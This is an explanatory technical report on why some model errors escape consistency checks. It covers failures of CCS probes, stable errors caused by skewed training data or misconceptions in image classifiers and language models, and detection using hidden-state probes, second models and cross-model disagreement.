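*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can satisfy the CCS condition without tracking truth. Such a probe can be built from any feature that splits the questions into two groups, such as whether a film review mentions an actor. For questions in the first group, the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version. For the second group, it does the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and are as far from 0.5 as possible, so the loss is zero even though the probe's outputs depend only on the feature and not on the right answers.

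They then showed that this happens in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt asking whether a film review was positive. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS sorted the reviews by sentiment no better than chance. In many training runs, it sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy.

A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert that everyone copies. CCS mostly learned to predict Alice's opinion. In a third version, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, but almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the relevant topic.

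The consistency condition may not be responsible for CCS's successes. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, makes similar predictions when applied to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" versions. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that this method was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. It doesn't use CCS's loss, so CCS's success seems to come mostly from pairing the two versions.

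The proof shows only that misleading probes exist. Training may not find them, and a linear probe may be unable to represent many of them. Farquhar and colleagues accept both points. Truth could also be the most prominent difference in ordinary prompts, and CCS did well on prompts without added distractions.

The test with wrongly answered questions is further evidence for CCS, but it is less demanding than the Alice test. All the questions had the same kind of misleading introduction, so the probe could hardly use the introduction to separate them. Alice's opinion changed from question to question, so the probe could have tracked her opinion instead of the truth. Real text contains many features that could mislead a probe in this way, including the views of the person asking.

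*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to the third step of CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is their last word, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth.

CCS has also done badly as an error detector for open-ended answers. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, its average AUROC was 0.598 for Llama-3 and 0.522 for Qwen-2.5, well below the linear probe's. A user could test a CCS probe on a few labelled questions to see whether it had learned the wrong feature, but could also use those labels to train an ordinary probe.

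## Why do some errors pass every consistency check?

Consistency checks compare a model's outputs with each other, not with the right answer. A mistake that affects every output in the same way leaves them in agreement, so the check finds nothing. For a model that returns a number, write the output for copy i of an input as

fᵢ = y + b + eᵢ

where y is the right answer, b is the error that all the copies share and eᵢ is the error that varies from copy to copy. The difference between two outputs is

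fᵢ − fⱼ = eᵢ − eⱼ

so the shared error cancels out. A model that measures every tumour as 5 mm too long will do so on the original scan and on every blurred copy, and making 100 copies instead of six won't reveal it.

A consistency check misses stable errors, which are wrong answers that stay the same under the check. An error can be stable under one check but not another. For example, a language model may repeat a wrong answer 15 times but change it when the user rewords the question. An attacker can cause stable errors deliberately, but they also occur without an attack.

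### Where stable errors come from

Four causes are plausible, and the evidence for them varies.

| Cause | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed training data | A classifier that saw few scans of a disease labels them "normal" | Controlled experiment on images |
| Misleading cues that survive the change | A classifier treats a printed marker on a scan as a sign of pneumonia | Controlled experiments on language models |
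| Widespread misconceptions | A language model repeats a popular myth | Comparison of question sets |
| Training that rewards the same answer | A network learns to give a blurred copy the original's label, right or wrong | Indirect |

A slight blur weakens random noise but leaves a printed marker readable, so a model that relies on the marker can repeat the same error. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested the effect of such misleading cues on language models. Misleading correlations in the training data produced confident false answers that were hard to detect with confidence scores or probes on the hidden states. Larger models still made these errors, as did models trained to refuse questions they couldn't answer.

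The evidence for the last cause is indirect. Bahat and Shakhnarovich found that averaging over mirrored copies helped a network less if it had trained on mirrored images, but they didn't count stable errors, so their result doesn't show that such training creates them.

### Rare diseases in retinal scans

Kalita and Singh found many stable errors on their small retinal scans by subtracting a classifier's average consistency score from its accuracy. For ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on everyday photographs and given a new final layer, this gap was 0.629 − 0.930 = −0.301. The same kind of network had a gap of only −0.066 on photographs of scenes.

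This network mislabelled 37.1% of the retinal scans, but its prediction changed on only 8.7% of the altered copies. Even if all those changed predictions were on copies of mislabelled scans, the network would have kept its wrong prediction on 77% of the copies of those scans. One of the six alterations had no effect on the retinal scans, but excluding it only lowers the figure to 72%.

One possible explanation is that features learned from everyday photographs don't suit retinas. The table compares the original ResNet-18 with two versions that had more training on retinal scans.

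| Version of ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Average consistency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final layer trained on retinal scans | 0.629 | 0.930 | −0.301 |
| All layers retrained on retinal scans | 0.742 | 0.898 | −0.156 |
| Trained from scratch on retinal scans | 0.753 | 0.959 | −0.206 |

The network trained without everyday photographs still had a large gap. When its training had made it about as accurate as the first version, its gap was −0.331, slightly worse than the first version's. Unsuitable features therefore can't fully explain the gap.

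The mix of diagnoses explains more of these errors. In the training data, 47.2% of the scans were normal and only 8.0% showed drusen (deposits under the retina), while the test set had equal numbers of all four diagnoses. The first version of the network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its other predictions.

In the earlier example of two classes on a line, with centres at −2 and +2, a misplaced border made wrong answers stable. Skewed training data can misplace the border. If the left-hand class is 49 times as common in training, the best border for that data moves from 0 to ln(49) / 4 = 0.97. Many inputs from the rare class then lie well inside the common class's region, where small changes to the inputs can't correct the model's wrong answers.

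One can correct for a known change in the mix by adding a constant to each logit:

corrected zₖ = zₖ + ln(share of class k in use / share of class k in training)

Suppose a scan has logits of 2.0 for normal and 1.0 for drusen, with the other two classes far lower. The correction adds ln(0.25 / 0.472) = −0.64 to the normal logit and ln(0.25 / 0.080) = 1.14 to the drusen logit. The new logits are 1.36 and 2.14, so the prediction changes from normal to drusen.

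Across 33 training runs on retinal scans, this correction reduced the average gap from −0.264 to −0.162, about 40%, and raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. Estimating the new mix from unlabelled scans worked less well, leaving a gap of −0.224. The rest of the gap remains unexplained.

On scans with the same mix as the training data, the gap for the fully retrained ResNet-18 was only −0.021, partly because drusen are rare there and errors on them have little effect on overall accuracy. A hospital with that mix of patients could see a gap this small and still miss most cases of drusen.

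### Making two classes rare on purpose

To test the explanation, Kalita and Singh removed most of the birds and cats from the CIFAR-10 training data, then tested ResNet-18 on an equal number of images from each class. Recall is the share of bird and cat images that the network labelled correctly.

| Birds and cats kept | Recall on birds and cats | Their label stability | Gap, all classes | Gap after correction |
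|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.77 | 0.87 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.81 | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 0.09 | 0.82 | −0.175 | −0.083 |

With 2% of the images kept, the error rate on birds and cats rose from 23% to 91%, but their label stability fell only from 0.87 to 0.82, so a user watching label stability would have seen almost nothing wrong. Only the training mix changed, which makes this good evidence that skewed data can cause stable errors. The correction removed most of the additional gap, unlike on the retinal scans.

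### An under-trained model that looks stable

A model can also look stable because its confidence is too low to change much. Kalita and Singh trained one final layer for a CIFAR-10 network for only 50 steps. With this layer, the network was right 79.3% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.255, not far above the 0.10 it would have if it guessed uniformly among the ten classes.

The less-trained model made more than twice as many errors as the fully trained version, but its consistency score was nearly as high, at 0.945 compared with 0.955. The scores imply that the six changes moved its confidence by about 0.02 on average, less than the 0.03 for the fully trained version. Its label stability was also high, at 0.909.

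A calibration check would have flagged this model, because its accuracy was 0.54 above its average confidence. Consistency scores are better at detecting a model whose predictions vary at random. When Kalita and Singh left 90% dropout on during testing, which disables random parts of the network on every pass, label stability dropped to 0.249.

### Language models that repeat the same wrong answer

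The main study of stable errors in language models is *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which calls them self-consistent errors. For each question, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more at a moderate temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a stable error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

This definition is strict because one different answer among the 15 samples makes an error inconsistent. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that all 15 samples contain it is 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46. Some errors that count as inconsistent would therefore look consistent to a user who drew only a few samples.

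Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and stable errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so stable errors made up a larger share of the total. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 stable ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each. The larger model makes half as many errors, but the share that sampling can't detect rises from 25% to 50%.

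They then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately, using equal numbers of errors and the same number of correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.925 | 0.792 |

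Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, and its result here follows largely from how these errors are defined. If every error has an entropy of zero, no correct answer can score as more consistent. At best, every correct answer ties with every error, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Small departures from this limit are possible because entropy is calculated from a separate set of samples. Across four models and two question sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.363 to 0.543.

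The probe's drop on stable errors is more informative because the definition of a stable error doesn't require it. A probe could find signs of an error even when every answer agrees. The probe still detected stable errors much better than chance, but the hidden states seem to separate them from correct answers less clearly. Training the probe on trivia and testing it on science lowered its AUROC on stable errors further, to 0.729.

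### Stable errors in later models

Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, who sampled each model 50 times per question. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the tests, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those tests. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate.

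On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, even though participants wrote their own prompts. Only two or three people tried each question on average, so this doesn't show that the errors would occur with every wording. More consistent answers were still more often right for every model tested.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same answer for only 35% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Reordering the options can therefore expose some answers that only look stable under repeated sampling, but it also makes the model change correct answers.

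In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce an output with a given property and then judge whether the output had it. The more consistent models also repeated more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after accounting for benchmark performance. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes the mistakes, but the result is a reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency.

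Written reasoning can make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which keeps the weights the same. He sampled eight answers per problem and measured the chance that two wrong answers match. With n wrong answers, of which nₐ give answer a,

collision = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

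If all eight answers are wrong, with one appearing five times and another three times, the collision (the share of pairs of wrong answers that match) is (20 + 6) / 56 = 0.46. It would be 1 if all eight matched. Reasoning raised the average collision in all ten combinations of model and problem set. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509.

Reasoning also made errors much less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. A user is still better off with reasoning on, but the remaining errors are likely to agree with each other more often.

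### Misconceptions and guesses

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives an example of a mistake that is stable in one model but not in another. Asked about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline however the options were ordered, although tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin doesn't. Llama3-8B also chose tetracycline with the original order, but changed its answer when the options were reordered.

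They repeated such tests with 16 models. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular myths, most errors persisted when the prompt changed. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, many more answers varied, which suggests the models were guessing. This fits the idea that models learn widespread misconceptions as firmly as facts. However, the question sets differ in other ways, and they didn't vary how often a myth appeared in the training data.

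Ganesh and colleagues compared the average scores that four detectors gave to right and wrong answers on three question sets. The averages differed significantly in 6 of the 12 cases, but none of those six was on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Their conclusion that common detectors detect consistency rather than correctness is therefore too strong, and it fits misconceptions better than errors in general.

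### Which hallucinations do uncertainty methods miss?

In October 2026, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, divided wrong answers into three groups by rewording each question and changing the instructions and sampling settings:

- A *semantic illusion* is an error that at least one variation corrects.
- *Expressed uncertainty* means that no variation gives the right answer, but the model admits doubt in at least one.
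- A *confabulation* is an error that no variation corrects and about which the model never admits doubt.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details. Confabulation in their sense is not quite the same as a stable error in this report, because a model can give a different wrong answer to each variation. A semantic illusion can be stable under repeated sampling if only rewording the question corrects it.

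The study evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The table shows how the wrong answers divided into groups, and what share of each group the seven uncertainty-based methods missed. The last two columns show results when the model was given an instruction inviting it to say "I don't know".

| Group | Share of errors | Missed | Share, doubt invited | Missed, doubt invited |
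|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

Inviting the model to express doubt moved most of the confabulations into the expressed-uncertainty group. On average, the methods missed half of the confabulations that remained, but these were only 4% of the errors. The miss rate had a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points across methods, so the average is a poor estimate for any one method.

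Inviting the model to say "I don't know" may be more useful than the miss rates suggest, because it revealed doubt about many errors that rewording alone couldn't correct. A user would also need to know how often the model says this when it can answer the question, which the miss rates don't measure.

The best signal differed by group. Stated doubt was best for expressed uncertainty and worst for confabulations. Signals from the hidden states were the best uncertainty signals for confabulations. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that probes remain more reliable than semantic entropy on stable errors.

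### Asking a second model

A second model can expose a stable error if it doesn't share the cause. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. They therefore let a second model read the question and the first model's answer, and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. The final error score combines both probes:

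score = (1 − λ) · first model's probe + λ · second model's probe

λ is a weight between 0 and 1, set using labelled answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, with Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, the AUROC on stable errors rose from 0.792 to 0.866. The second model doesn't have to generate any text, so the check adds only one pass through it.

The choice of second model matters. The next table is for stable errors by Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

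| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The small Llama model was no better than the first model's own probe, but combining the two helped, so they must have detected partly different errors. With the large models, almost all the gain came from the second model alone. A user who can run a 70-billion-parameter model on every question might do better to have that model answer the questions.

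Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid the need for labelled errors. They measure how surprising the second model finds the first model's answer. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives token t a probability pₜ,

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ ln pₜ)

Higher perplexity suggests an error. For example, an answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10, while one whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.18.

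On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, checking answers with a second model had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own output. Results on trivia were mixed. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions with source passages, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.885 for Llama's perplexity on its own answers. A second model that lacks the relevant fact may assign low probability to the right answer as well as to wrong ones.

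*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that combining variation among one model's answers with disagreement between models detected errors better than checking one model's consistency alone. However, it warns that models with similar training data can all be wrong together.

### When models share their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

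This 60% isn't directly comparable with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because it counts only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% also includes those the second model got right. If the second model were wrong on 16% of the first model's stable errors, and repeated the same answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be 0.16 × 0.60 = 9.6%. Open-ended questions also allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice ones. A second model is therefore much more useful when it is right where the first is wrong than when both are wrong.

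Ding found shared errors between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same option on 10 of them. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model picks each wrong option. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. Some of the shared answers may be right, because a few of the answer keys appear to be wrong. On one question, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D, but the key gave B.

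Voting among many models doesn't catch the errors that most of them share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

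Forecasts have the same weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, while typical figures for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. For three forecasters whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging leaves a share of that variance equal to

(1 + 2ρ) / 3

At a correlation of 0.77, the average of the three forecasters has 85% of the error variance of a single forecaster. It would have 47% if the correlation were 0.2.
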